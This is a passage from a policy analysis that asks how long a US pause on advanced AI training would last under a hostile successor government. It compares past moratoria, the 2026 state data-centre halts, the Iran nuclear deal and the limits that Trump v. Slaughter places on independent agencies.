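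Opponents could also turn people against a pause that hardly affected them. In 1988 large majorities in Congress voted to add cover for catastrophic illness to Medicare and charge richer pensioners up to $800 a year for it. Opponents falsely claimed that every pensioner would pay the maximum. Support collapsed even among the poorer pensioners who stood to gain most, and Congress repealed the law about a year after passing it. Opponents of a pause could tell voters that it would take away the chatbots they already used.

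### Republican views in 2026

Republicans would oppose a pause today, but they disagree about how much else to reject. In September 2026 Trump called the warnings about AI a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail it needed was a strong and smart president. The same week Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could slow down if they wished, but the country could not have a moratorium "because then we will lose our edge to China" (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, disputed the word "hoax" but still wanted the industry to lead in writing its own rules.

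John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, went further. Asked about the most advanced models, he said that "guardrails there make sense to me", though he wanted a "light touch" and mentioned the race with China (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz (2026), in *Thune sees role for Congress on AI*). He has worked with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill that would make developers guard against catastrophic risks and submit to federal oversight. A president with Thune's views would probably end a pause and replace it with something milder, much as Trump brought back testing after revoking Biden's AI order. If the pause was meant to prevent superintelligence, that would still be a reversal.

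The party's populists are the best hope for a pause. Steve Bannon, Trump's former adviser, and the broadcaster Glenn Beck both signed the October 2025 statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, and Bannon appeared with Bernie Sanders at a "Pro-Human AI Assembly" in Washington in September 2026. Neither man holds office, but both have large conservative audiences and could influence a presidential primary.

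Events in Utah show that the leadership is hostile to AI regulation, but that a Republican who defies it can still win a primary. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed a bill that would have made developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations publish safety plans and report incidents. It cleared a House committee without dissent. On 12 February the White House told the leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). A White House that would fight a Republican's reporting law in a Republican state would fight a Democratic pause harder. Yet in June Fiefia challenged a sitting Republican senator in a primary and won with 69.5 percent of the vote. Opposing the White House on AI evidently did not ruin his chances, though voters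 may have chosen him for other reasons.

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, examined what makes legislators divide by party over AI. They surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and studied laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado. Only about 2 percent of the legislators they approached took part. Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to want regulation to start immediately, but 67 percent of Democrats favoured formal government regulation, compared with 38 percent of Republicans.

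The paper identifies four possible triggers of partisan conflict: how sponsors define the problem, what tool they choose, who speaks for the bill, and which existing policy area it falls into. An Idaho bill on algorithms used in bail decisions passed unanimously after its sponsor switched from talking about racial bias to talking about transparency. A Colorado bill on discrimination by insurers passed on a party-line vote in 2021, with insurers on one side and civil rights groups on the other. A year later, after six academics testified or wrote in support, the same legislature paused purchases of facial recognition by police and schools, with some Republican votes. That pause applied only to public bodies, so private companies could go on developing the technology.

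By these criteria a pause has some advantages. Catastrophic risk is a new problem that neither party owns, and scientists would make the case for a pause. But a pause would need formal regulation and more government capacity and expertise in AI, and Republicans in the survey were much less willing than Democrats to support either. Sponsors can also make a pause more partisan. Sanders's data-centre bill links its moratorium to climate policy and to sharing wealth with workers, which would invite Republicans to treat AI as part of their existing disputes with Democrats.

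Polls show less division among voters than among politicians. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 79 percent of Republicans and 88 percent of Democrats wanted to keep rules on AI safety even if development slowed. But supporting rules in general is easier than supporting a halt, and the midterm polls are only a rough guide to party differences. The Cato Institute reports that 58 percent of Ohio voters, 56 percent of Texans and 55 percent of Mississippians thought AI would hurt society. Trump won about 61 percent of Mississippi's vote in 2024. If the same people had voted in 2026 and everyone who had not supported him thought AI harmful, at least a quarter of his voters would have had to agree. The Democratic wave lowers that minimum, but some Democrats surely did not think AI harmful, which raises the likely share.

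Voters who called AI and data centres an important factor in their choice leaned Democratic in all three states, which suggests that the subject is beginning to divide the parties. Still, in October fewer than 1 percent of voters called it the most important issue in their vote for Congress, and voters in a Gallup poll ranked it tenth of eleven issues. A Republican president could therefore end a pause without angering many supporters, but would win few votes by doing so. With voters paying little attention, the companies' wishes would probably count for more.

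### Events that could change a successor's mind

A serious AI accident could lead a party that opposed a pause to keep it. In Germany, a government of Social Democrats and Greens passed a law in 2002 to phase out nuclear power. Angela Merkel's conservative-led coalition extended the reactors' lives in 2010. The politics changed within days of the Fukushima disaster in Japan in March 2011, although German reactors had not become more dangerous. The same coalition shut eight reactors and set 2022 as the date for closing the rest.

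The effect can fade. Patashnik and Zelizer warned in 2013 that the Dodd–Frank Act, which Democrats passed after the 2008 financial crisis with very few Republican votes, would be easier to attack as people's memories of the crisis weakened. In 2018 the Senate voted 67 to 31, with many Democrats in favour, to raise the size at which banks automatically faced the act's strictest rules from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion, failed five years later. A compute threshold set after an AI accident could likewise be raised ten years later, with the help of the party that had set it.

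An accident could also count against a pause. If an existing model caused it, opponents could say the pause had failed, or that companies needed to train better models to defend against the old ones. A government that wanted to keep the pause could reasonably answer that newer models might do more damage, but it would be defending a policy that had not prevented the accident voters had just seen.

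A recession during a pause would almost certainly reduce support for the pause. Investors have put vast sums into AI, and a halt might itself cause share prices to fall. The other party would blame the pause for the downturn, however much of it the pause had caused. If a recession came before the pause and voters blamed AI for their lost jobs, the recession would instead increase support for the pause, and a Republican might even campaign on keeping it.

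A Chinese lead would be the greatest threat to a pause, because a pause in America alone would help create one. If the American lead is about six months, as estimated, and a pause began in mid-2029, Chinese companies could catch up by the start of 2030, three years before a new president took office. Johnson and Thune, who disagree about guardrails, both mention China, so a visible Chinese lead would probably unite Republicans against the pause and worry many Democrats. But China might slow down without American advances to copy, as Zvi Mowshowitz expects, or suffer an accident of its own.

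The guess of 0.8 therefore seems reasonable, perhaps a little low, for a pause that binds only American companies and that Republicans associate with Sanders. If China had joined and was visibly complying, Johnson's main objection would be much weaker, and a successor who lifted the pause would also free Chinese developers from it. The chance that the successor wanted to end it might then be closer to 0.5.

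## How long earlier moratoria lasted

A moratorium is more like an AI pause than an executive order on union notices or an agency that pays farmers, because it also orders people to stop doing something they want to do. The table compares eight moratoria, all American except New Zealand's. A moratorium counts as surviving a change of party if the new president or government did not cut it short.

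| Activity halted | Who halted it, and how | End condition | Length | Changes of party survived | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New oil and gas exploration in New Zealand, mainly offshore | Labour-led coalition, by act of Parliament | None | 6 years 9 months (2018–2025) | 0 | Repeal by a National-led government |
| New leases to mine coal on federal land | Barack Obama's Interior Secretary, by order | A review due to take about three years | 14 months (2016–2017) | 0 | Order by Donald Trump's Interior Secretary |
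| Federal funding for research on new embryonic stem cell lines | George W. Bush, by presidential decision | None | 7 years 7 months (2001–2009) | 0 | Obama's executive order |
| Approvals of new gas exports | Joe Biden's Energy Department, by its own decision | A new study of prices and climate effects | 12 months (2024–2025) | 0 | Trump's order on his first day |
| Explosive nuclear tests | Congress, by law, and later presidents by choice | A foreign test after September 1996 | More than 33 years (since 1992) | 6 | Nothing so far |
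| Oil and gas leasing off most of the US coast | Congress, in yearly spending laws | End of each budget year, unless renewed | Nearly 27 years (1981–2008) | 2 | Congress let it lapse when oil prices soared |
| Federal funding for research that destroys human embryos | Congress, in yearly spending laws | End of each budget year, unless renewed | Nearly 31 years (since 1996) | 5 | Nothing so far |
| Federal funding for experiments that could make certain viruses more dangerous | Obama's White House, by its own decision | New rules for reviewing such work | 3 years 2 months (2014–2017) | 1 | Completion of the rules |

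### Halts that a new government ended

Jacinda Ardern's government in New Zealand announced in April 2018 that it would issue no new permits for offshore oil and gas exploration. Her Labour Party governed with the nationalist New Zealand First and the support of the Greens. The *Crown Minerals (Petroleum) Amendment Act 2018* became law seven weeks after its introduction. It barred new permits everywhere except on land in the Taranaki region, where the industry is based. Companies with existing permits kept them, along with the right to produce any gas they found.

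The conservative National Party promised to repeal New Zealand's 2018 ban on oil and gas exploration even before the ban passed, as The Hugo Group, a local advisory firm, recorded. National returned to office in November 2023. The repeal then took 20 months, although the country's parliament has a single chamber and no filibuster. A late dispute over who should pay to clean up old gas fields delayed the final vote. Parliament passed the repeal by 68 votes to 54, with every coalition party in favour and the opposition against, according to RNZ's *Government's repeal of 2018 oil and gas exploration ban passes final reading* (2025). It was enacted on 5 August 2025, according to *Crown Minerals Amendment Act 2025* (2025), a page from MBIE, the ministry in charge.

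New Zealand First belonged to both the government that imposed the ban and the one that repealed it. Farrar (2026), in *NZ First and the oil and gas ban*, a post on a blog sympathetic to National, quotes the journalist Audrey Young on the party's role in 2018. Its leader, Winston Peters, led the negotiations with Labour, and its minister Shane Jones said he fully backed the prime minister. As resources minister after 2023, Jones was responsible for the repeal. A party that accepts a halt to join a coalition government may not oppose ending it later.

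The climate minister told Parliament that the ban had led directly to gas shortages and volatile prices. That claim is hard to accept in full, because the ban did not affect existing permits and a new gas field usually takes many years to reach production. The ban may still have discouraged investment in fields already open. The industry has not come back quickly since the ban ended. Schuler (2026), in *New Zealand Awards First New Offshore Oil and Gas Exploration Permit*, reports that the first new permit came in July 2026, almost a year after the repeal, and that its holder will begin by studying existing geological data. Known gas reserves had by then fallen by 23 percent in a year.

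Labour promised to restore the ban in its 2026 manifesto, according to the Otago Daily Times (*‘Cost of living No 1 priority’*, 2026). Labour and its allies won 58 of the 130 seats in the 7 November election. The governing coalition won 65, one short of a majority, and was seeking the support of a new centrist party (*Parties to negotiate after no one wins majority in New Zealand election*, 2026).

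The American halts in this group ended much faster. In January 2016 Obama's Interior Secretary, Sally Jewell, stopped most new coal leasing while her department reviewed whether its prices were fair and how the coal affected the climate. Companies already held leases on about 20 years' worth of coal. Trump's Interior Secretary, Ryan Zinke, lifted the halt and cancelled the review in March 2017, ten weeks after the inauguration. Biden's Interior Secretary revoked Zinke's order in 2021 but did not bring the moratorium back. A Montana judge reinstated it in 2022, and an appeals court overturned his decision in 2024.

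In January 2024 the Energy Department stopped approving new exports of liquefied natural gas to countries without a free-trade agreement with the United States until it could update its studies. A Louisiana judge blocked the halt in July, but the department approved only one more project before Biden left office. It published the new study in December, and Trump ordered approvals to restart before the public comment period on it had ended.

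George W. Bush announced in August 2001 that the government would pay for research on embryonic stem cells only if the cells came from existing lines (populations of cells that scientists keep growing in a laboratory). Congress voted to loosen the limits in 2006, when Republicans controlled both chambers, and again in 2007 under Democrats. Bush vetoed both bills. Obama removed the limits seven weeks after taking office.

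None of these three American halts lasted three months under a president who opposed it. Their lengths differ because Bush imposed his in the first year of an eight-year presidency, while Obama and Biden imposed theirs in their last full year. By the same logic, a president who ordered an AI pause soon after taking office could expect it to last for years, while one who waited until the final year might see it last a few months.

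### Halts that outlasted their sponsors

In September 1992 Congress voted to stop US nuclear tests for nine months, allow a few until September 1996, and then ban them unless another country tested. George H. W. Bush disliked these limits but signed the spending bill that contained them. Bill Clinton never conducted the permitted tests. In 1996 he signed a treaty banning all nuclear explosions, which the Senate rejected three years later.

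India's nuclear test in May 1998 lifted the legal ban under the ban's own terms. Since then the moratorium has lasted only because successive presidents chose to keep it. George W. Bush opposed the treaty but did not resume testing, and neither did Trump in his first term. This is the only halt in the table that presidents of both parties have kept for decades without a legal duty to do so.

On 30 October 2025 Trump wrote that he had told the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. His Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. In February 2026 American officials accused China of carrying out a secret explosive test in 2020, which China denied. These events have weakened the moratorium, but an explosive test would still take time to prepare. Official estimates are at least six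 months for a simple underground test and two years or more for a fully instrumented one.

At the end of 1981, under Ronald Reagan, Congress halted new oil leasing off part of the California coast by forbidding the Interior Department to spend money on it. Later spending laws extended the halt to most of the Pacific and Atlantic coasts and the eastern Gulf of Mexico. Republicans from Florida and California supported it alongside Democrats because their voters feared oil on the beaches. The halt lasted through Republican and Democratic Congresses and two changes of party in the White House.

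High oil prices ended Congress's ban on new offshore drilling leases, which it had renewed every year. In July 2008 crude passed $145 a barrel, American drivers were paying more than $4 a gallon, and George W. Bush lifted a separate presidential ban on the same waters. Democrats controlled both chambers of Congress, but they let the congressional ban expire on 30 September, five weeks before an election. The lapse had little effect on drilling. Obama proposed leasing off the southern Atlantic coast in March 2010 but dropped the idea after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which began three weeks later. By the end of 2024 the government had still not sold a new lease off the Atlantic or Pacific coast. An AI company would need only months to exploit a similar lapse, and the effects could be permanent.

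The ban on federal funding for research that destroys human embryos began in January 1996, when a Republican Congress put it into a spending law that Clinton signed. Congress has renewed it every year, including years when Democrats held both chambers. In 1999, government lawyers narrowed its effect by deciding that it did not cover research on stem cells that others had extracted with private money. An appeals court accepted that reading in 2011.

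The halt on virus research began in October 2014, after accidents at government laboratories. The White House stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease, and asked researchers already doing such work to stop voluntarily. It planned to resume funding once it had rules for deciding which experiments were worth the risk. Advisers reported in 2016, and the White House issued guidance eleven days before Obama left office. Trump's health department adopted a review process and lifted the halt in December 2017. In May 2025 Trump ordered a new halt to funding for dangerous experiments of this kind until officials had written stricter rules.

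### Testing the explanations

The next table compares the eight cases on six possible explanations. Several entries are judgement calls, especially those on whether the other party accepted the halt.

| Activity halted | Legislature enacted it | Other party accepted it | Commercial value | Price shock | Substitutes | Rivals also stopped | Hostile successor ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
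| Gas exploration (New Zealand) | Yes | No | Moderate | Yes | Some | No | Yes |
| Coal leases | No | No | Low | No | Many | No | Yes |
| Stem cell funding | No | No | Low | No | Some | No | Yes |
| Gas export approvals | No | No | High | No | Some | No | Yes |
| Nuclear tests | Yes | Yes | None | No | Many | Yes | No |
| Offshore leasing | Yes | Yes | High | Yes | Many | No | No |
| Embryo research funding | Yes | Mostly | Low | No | Some | No | No |
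| Virus research funding | No | Yes | Low | No | Some | No | No |

The events of March 2009 give the clearest comparison between two restrictions on closely related research, one set by a president and the other by law. On 9 March Obama removed the limits Bush had set on stem cell funding. Two days later he signed a spending law that renewed the ban on funding the destruction of embryos. The ban survived, but Obama also had less reason to fight it, because the 1999 interpretation already allowed him to fund most of the research he wanted.

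Legal form doesn't explain how long two of the moratoria lasted. New Zealand's ban was repealed even though it was a statute, but it lacked the protection that the filibuster gives American laws. The virus halt was only an executive decision, yet it lasted until its planned end.

**Support from both parties** fits every case as an explanation of how long a moratorium lasted. Obama's halts on coal leases and virus research are another useful comparison, since both were executive decisions tied to a review and both were in force when Trump took office in January 2017. Trump had campaigned on reviving coal, and his administration cancelled the coal review before it was finished. Neither party had made an issue of the virus research, so the new officials completed the process they had inherited. Timing may explain part of the difference, because the virus review was nearly done by the inauguration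 and the coal review had barely started.

This explanation is partly circular, because the easiest way to tell whether the other party accepted a halt is to see whether it kept the halt in office. In New Zealand, National made its opposition plain from the start by announcing its intentions in 2018. But someone judging the embryo ban in 1996 might have expected a later Democratic Congress to drop it.

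**Commercial value.** Companies would have paid heavily to drill off Florida or California, yet Congress kept the drilling ban there for nearly 27 years. Low commercial value does not protect a moratorium that a party has promised to repeal. Trump ended the moratorium on new coal leases within weeks of taking office in 2017, although the leases were worth little. When the government offered 167 million tons of coal in Montana in 2025, the only bid was $186,000.

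Even the most expensive of these halts let companies keep running their current business. Coal companies kept their leases, gas exporters kept the approvals they had, and oil companies continued drilling in the central and western Gulf. An AI pause that let companies keep selling existing models would take a similar form. But investors in AI companies are paying for future models, which a pause would forbid. No halt in the table put as much money at stake as an AI pause would.

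High oil prices in 2008 ended a halt on offshore drilling that had survived two changes of party control. In New Zealand, ministers used high power prices to justify repeal, but National had committed to repeal years before the shortage. The other halts ended or survived without a price shock. For an AI pause, the offshore drilling case is mostly a warning that the pause's own supporters may abandon it under pressure. The formula in the earlier estimate does not include that risk.

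**Substitutes.** Almost every halted activity had some substitute, so having one does not by itself explain why some halts lasted and others did not. It may matter who receives the substitute. When the United States stopped testing nuclear weapons, it began spending billions of dollars a year on computer simulations and on experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. The money went to the weapons laboratories, whose directors would have been the most persuasive witnesses for a return to testing and who must report every year whether the weapons still work without it. An AI pause could similarly pay AI laboratories for research on existing models, though no plausible grant would equal the income they hoped to earn from new ones.

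Of the earlier moratoria, only the halt to nuclear testing was broadly mutual. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990, Britain in 1991, and France and China in 1996. It is also the only case in which the halted activity was part of a contest between great powers, as advanced AI is. Trump justified his 2025 statement by saying that other countries were testing, and the 1992 law had treated a foreign test as a reason to resume. Both suggest that mutual restraint matters a great deal in such a contest, but one case is not enough to prove it. By contrast, the bans on funding embryo research lasted even though British scientists could do the same work with public money.

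### How much eight cases can show

A perfect fit across eight cases is easy to obtain. If an explanation divides the cases into two groups of four and the outcomes fall at random, it has a one in 70 chance of matching all eight. With six such explanations to choose from, the chance that at least one matches perfectly is about one in twelve. The real chance is higher, because whoever fills in the table already knows the outcomes.

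The table cannot show how often moratoria survive, because its eight cases are all fairly well known and it omits halts that quietly expired or that nobody opposed. Hostile successors ended four of the eight, but a different list could have given one or seven.

Two other halts show how much the choice of cases can affect the conclusion. In January 2021 Biden paused new oil and gas leasing on federal land, and a judge blocked the pause that June, so a change of party did not cause its failure. California passed a law in 1976 that bars new nuclear power stations until the federal government has approved a permanent way to dispose of nuclear waste. The government never has, and the law was still in force in 2025, after four changes of party in the governor's office. California's halt has lasted partly because its end condition has not been met and partly because power companies had little wish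 to build.

In these cases, a change of party did not always end a halt, even one that industry wanted lifted, and a statute did not always protect one. None involved a halt that one party imposed on a profitable industry over the other's determined opposition and that then survived when the opposing party governed. An AI pause enacted by one party over such opposition would therefore have no precedent here for surviving a change of party control.

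### The data centre moratoria of 2026

Several American states and towns stopped approving new data centres in 2026, and the results will be known while Congress is still debating a pause.

New York became the first state to pause new data centres when Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, signed an executive order on 14 July that stops state environmental permits for them for up to a year. According to MeriTalk SLG's *New York Pauses New Hyperscale Data Centers for Up to One Year*, the order covers sites able to use at least 50 megawatts whose applications were not complete when it took effect. It exempts sites used mainly for research, medicine, education or manufacturing, and does not affect local permits. State officials must study the environmental effects of building and running data centres during the pause, according to ECOS's *New York Governor Issues First Statewide Moratorium on Large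 Scale Data Centers*.

New York's one-year halt on data center construction ends early if officials finish the new standards sooner (CBS News' *New York enacts nation's first statewide moratorium on data centers*). Unlike the federal coal and gas halts, it has both a task to complete and a deadline. If the work runs late, Hochul will have to choose between renewing the halt and letting construction resume without the standards.

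On 4 June the legislature passed its own one-year moratorium, by 44 votes to 16 in the Senate and 102 to 39 in the Assembly (Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026)). The bill would go further by covering data centers from 20 megawatts instead of 50. One of its main sponsors, Senator Kristen Gonzalez, had earlier wanted three years (Axios' *AI scrambles the political map*). Hochul has until the end of December to sign or veto it, and had done neither by 23 November (WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026)).

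In Texas the moratorium began under a Republican, Greg Abbott, who had supported data centres only months before. On 3 August he stopped new ones from connecting to the state grid and ordered an audit of their power demand, environmental effects and tax breaks. He later stopped the state from issuing them air-quality permits. At the time, the grid operator had requests from data centres for more than 400 gigawatts, according to La Razón's *Centros de datos en Texas enfrentan futuro incierto tras victoria demócrata* (2026). According to the same article, Abbott never declared a formal moratorium, and the audit and the permit ban were due to end in late 2026.

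Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who will be the first Democratic governor of Texas since 1995. She takes office on 19 January and plans to block all data centre approvals until the legislature passes laws on water, electricity, tax incentives and residents' say in new projects (Infobae's *Texas mantendrá congelados los nuevos centros de datos* (2026)). She told CNN that new projects should wait for laws that protect residents (The Korea Times' *Texas governor-elect says state will have laws to shield citizens* (2026)).

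Her plan has no end date. The Texas legislature meets for 140 days every two years, so if it passes nothing by the end of May 2027, the freeze could last until the 2029 session unless she calls a special session or drops the freeze. She may also struggle to impose it, because the commissioners who oversee permits and the grid serve staggered six-year terms. Those in office in January will be Abbott's appointees, and she cannot simply dismiss them.

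Texas is a weak test of what a hostile successor would do, because Hinojosa wants a stricter halt than the one she will inherit. But it shows a Republican governor stopping a valuable industry within months of promoting it, because of rural voters and the state of the grid. That is some evidence that Republican governments will not always side with AI companies.

On 3 November, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres and favoured limits in all but one, in Harwood, North Dakota, according to The National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). Mother Jones' *Midterm rout for data centers* (2026) reports that 77 percent of voters across all the measures sided against the data centres. It also cites an estimate by Data Center Resistance, a campaign group, that technology companies and their allies outspent local campaigners by about 100 to 1.

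Most of the data center measures are narrower than a ban. Many apply only above a threshold, typically 25 megawatts, and some last only 180 days. State laws often protect projects that already have approval. At least six places voted for outright bans, according to The New Republic's *10 States With Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). One Kansas measure imposes a ten-year ban on sites that use more than 100,000 gallons of water a day. A new local council can't reverse it without another public vote, but the state legislature probably could, because it can usually override local rules.

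New York has also banned toys with built-in AI chatbots for five years, under a law Hochul signed on 24 November (WAMC's *WNYC's Jon Campbell discusses how Gov. Hochul has positioned herself* (2026)). If the ban runs its full length, it will still be in force when the winner of the 2030 election for governor takes office. The toys are worth little to the large AI companies, though, so the ban's survival would be weak evidence that a halt to training would last.

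### Restricting construction and pausing development

A moratorium on data centres leaves companies free to train any model in existing data centres, or in new ones below the size limit. A site just under New York's 50-megawatt limit could hold about 36,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, if each needs 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. Running at 40 percent of their top speed of about 10^15 operations per second each, the chips would take around eight days to perform 10^25 operations, the threshold at which the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act's pause would begin, and newer chips would take less time.

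Even a national halt to construction would slow AI progress but not stop it. If the halt kept the supply of chips from growing while algorithms improved at full speed, two years would delay progress by about 13 months under the growth rates assumed earlier. Developers could make up some of that delay by replacing old chips with new ones in existing buildings and moving chips from serving customers to training.

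State and local moratoria would achieve less than that, because companies can build elsewhere. Tech:NYC, which represents companies including Google and Meta, warned that New York's order would push investment out of the state (WXXI News' *Hochul draws cheers, jeers over statewide data center moratorium* (2026)). The Cato Institute points to Google's plan to spend $15 billion expanding its data centres in Malaysia. Unlike a state order, a federal pause could bind American companies wherever they train.

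Construction halts have political advantages that a pause would lack. Most Republicans oppose having new data centres in their communities, and Axios describes activists from the old Tea Party movement protesting against them while the White House keeps its distance. The National Law Review expects the restrictions to leave existing data centres with less new competition and perhaps higher rents. Some owners might therefore defend a construction halt, but they would have no similar reason to support a pause.

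The demands behind data-centre moratoria are also easier to satisfy than those behind an AI pause. A state can require data centres to pay for their own power lines, and within a year or two it can check whether household bills have stopped rising. Once it has such rules, it can lift the moratorium without anyone calling that a defeat. Supporters of an AI pause have no equally simple test for when advanced systems have become safe, so a successor who wanted to resume training could not take credit for meeting one.

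## Designs meant to outlast the party that enacts them

A pause can lose much of its effect years before anyone repeals it. AI companies decide what to buy and build partly by guessing how long the rules will last. If they expect a pause to end at the next election, they can stockpile chips, sue, move their training abroad or wait. A credible commitment is a promise that others believe will outlast the government that made it. Measures that protect a pause from a hostile successor matter from the first day, because they change what companies and foreign governments do before that successor takes office.

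### What companies do when they expect a reversal

In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott explained why a government's promises can fail even if the government never changes. In one of their examples, a government wants no houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never build dams there. Builders know that once enough houses stand on the plain, the government will want to protect them, so they build anyway. The government then builds the dams, because the policy that was best to announce is no longer the best one to carry out.

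An AI pause has the same weakness. Its sponsors want companies to believe that chips bought for training will sit idle. But if a company buys them anyway, and its shareholders and lenders come to depend on their value, any government will face pressure to let the company use them.

Dieter Helm, Cameron Hepburn and Richard Mash applied the idea to climate policy in 2003. A government promises a high carbon price so that power companies will invest in cleaner plants. Once they have invested, the government is tempted to lower the price to please consumers, and companies that foresee this do not invest. Elections make the problem worse, because the next government never made the promise. The three economists proposed giving control of the carbon price to an independent agency, as many countries had done with interest rates. Roland Ismer and Karsten Neuhoff suggested that governments sell contracts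 that pay out if the carbon price falls below a set level, so that a reversal would cost the treasury money.

Suppose an AI company can spend C on chips during a pause and would gain V from having them if the pause ended at the next inauguration. Stockpiling is profitable if q × V is greater than C, where q is the probability that the pause ends then. With the earlier estimates of q, 0.4 for an executive order and 0.22 for a statute, the gain must be more than 2.5 times the cost under an order and more than about 4.5 times the cost under a statute. The company can also use the chips to serve customers while it waits, which lowers C, so some stockpiling would probably happen under any pause.

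At the growth rates assumed earlier, about 13 months of the delay from a two-year pause depend on whether companies stop adding chips, which depends on whether they expect the next election to lead to repeal. Expecting repeal also makes it more likely, because a company that has stockpiled chips will lobby harder for it.

Firms in other industries respond to expected policy reversals, though the evidence mostly concerns investment that governments wanted to encourage. Brandon Julio and Youngsuk Yook found that companies in 48 countries cut investment by an average of about 5 percent in election years between 1980 and 2005. Kira Fabrizio found that American states' targets for renewable power attracted less new investment in states that had earlier passed and then repealed a reform of their electricity markets. Wind developers rushed to finish projects before a federal tax credit expired,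 and new installations then fell by 93 percent in 2000, 73 percent in 2002 and 77 percent in 2004, each time after Congress had let the credit lapse.

The AI industry itself has stockpiled chips and moved training. In 2023 the Financial Times reported that Chinese internet companies had ordered about $5 billion worth of the chips Nvidia could still legally sell them, because they feared Washington would tighten its rules. Chinese developers also rented restricted chips in overseas data centres, and the Commerce Department did not issue a rule against this until 16 November 2026, according to Lau and colleagues. The Chinese companies expected tighter limits, whereas American companies would be expecting looser ones, but either would benefit from having chips when the rules change.

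### The Iran nuclear agreement

Foreign governments also have to judge whether American promises will outlast the party that makes them. In July 2015 Iran agreed with the United States and five other powers to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Barack Obama did not submit the agreement to the Senate as a treaty, because he would not have won the necessary two-thirds vote. In March 2015, 47 Republican senators had written to Iran's leaders that the next president could revoke such an agreement "with the stroke of a pen".

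Donald Trump withdrew the United States from the Iran nuclear agreement on 8 May 2018, less than two and a half years after it took effect. International inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying. European governments wanted to continue, and the European Union forbade its companies to obey the renewed American sanctions, but the companies would not risk losing the American market. The French oil company Total left a large gas project it had joined in 2017. Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits in mid-2019, and by April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60 percent, when the agreed limit was 3.67 percent. When Joe Biden tried to revive the agreement, Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would withdraw. Biden could not give one, and the talks failed.

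Iran signed despite the senators' warning, which suggests that an agreement is possible even when its credibility is weak. But weak credibility affects what the other side gives up. Iran shipped almost all its enriched uranium abroad and filled the core of a reactor with concrete, but it put about two-thirds of its centrifuges into storage instead of destroying them. China might likewise agree to limit AI training while keeping its chips in warehouses and its engineers at work on algorithms.

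One advantage of an AI agreement over the Iran nuclear deal is that an early American exit would do less harm to the other side. Iran made many of its concessions first and received the benefits of trade slowly. If the United States and China stopped large training runs on the same day, each would get what it wanted for as long as the other complied. If the United States withdrew in 2033, China's only loss would be the progress it had given up, and it could resume training too.

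### Why parties try to protect their policies

Terry Moe, a political scientist at Stanford, began a 1989 essay with the claim that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective." He argued that the groups that win a political fight know their opponents may soon run the agency they are creating, so they write detailed rules, deadlines and rights to sue into the law. These provisions bind the opponents later but also hamper the agency from the start. The losers usually have enough votes to demand concessions, and they ask for features that weaken the agency.

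Rui de Figueiredo questioned in 2002 whether parties would always protect their policies in this way. In his model, two parties alternate in power over many years. If one puts its policies beyond the other's reach, the other will do the same when it takes office, and both will be worse off. A party may therefore leave its policies unprotected if it expects to return to office often. A group that seldom wins has the most reason to protect its policies, because it may not get another chance.

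The two American parties have shared power almost evenly since 1981, so the model predicts restraint from their leaders. But supporters of a pause are one wing of one party, and a majority willing to enact a pause may exist only once. They are likely to ask for strong protection, and Democratic leaders, thinking of the next Republican majority, are likely to resist. David Lewis found that Congress tends to shield new agencies from the president when different parties control the two branches. Congress would also lack that motive if it enacted a pause under unified government.

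### Independent agencies after *Trump v. Slaughter*

The traditional way to make a policy outlast the party that enacted it was to give it to a commission whose members the president could not dismiss for disagreeing with him. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) removed most of the value of this design. The Federal Trade Commission has five members with seven-year terms, and the law had allowed a president to remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Trump dismissed its two Democrats in March 2025, saying only that their service did not fit his priorities. On 29 June 2026 the Court ruled for him 6–3 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had allowed such limits on removal.

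The majority's test would cover almost any AI regulator. Under that test, an agency exercises executive power when it enforces a law against private parties, for example by issuing binding rules, judging cases itself or suing in federal court. A body that stopped companies from training models would do all three. On the same day, the Court voted five to four to keep the Federal Reserve governors' protection from removal. Paul, Weiss' *Supreme Court Overrules Humphrey's Executor but Preserves the Fed's Independence* explains that the majority placed the Federal Reserve in the tradition of the first two national banks, which the founding generation had kept out of the president's control. An AI commission has no comparable precedent. Crowell & Moring report that Senator-elect Abdul El-Sayed wants an independent AI safety agency, but Congress can probably no longer stop the president from removing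 such an agency's leaders at will.

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) lists some tools that Congress still has. Congress can require a quorum, meaning a minimum number of members before a commission may act. It can also add procedural steps or require a supermajority vote, which would usually mean winning over a member from the minority party. The Congressional Research Service warns that these rules could leave an agency unable to act quickly, or at all.

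Congress gave the Federal Election Commission six seats, with no more than three for one party, and required four votes for most decisions. The commissioners have often split evenly and let complaints drop, and in spring 2025 the commission lost its quorum. Such paralysis is bad for enforcing a rule, but it would preserve a pause that only a vote of the commission could lift. If the president dismissed the members who refused to lift it, their seats would be empty and the pause would continue.

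A hostile president with a Senate majority could get around this arrangement by filling the minority seats with people who belonged to the other party only on paper. The Senate usually lets the opposing leader suggest names for such seats, but no law requires it to. Congress would also risk a lawsuit. The Supreme Court has ruled that a president must control executive officers, so it might not accept a rule that lets one minority appointee block him.

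### Making the pause the default

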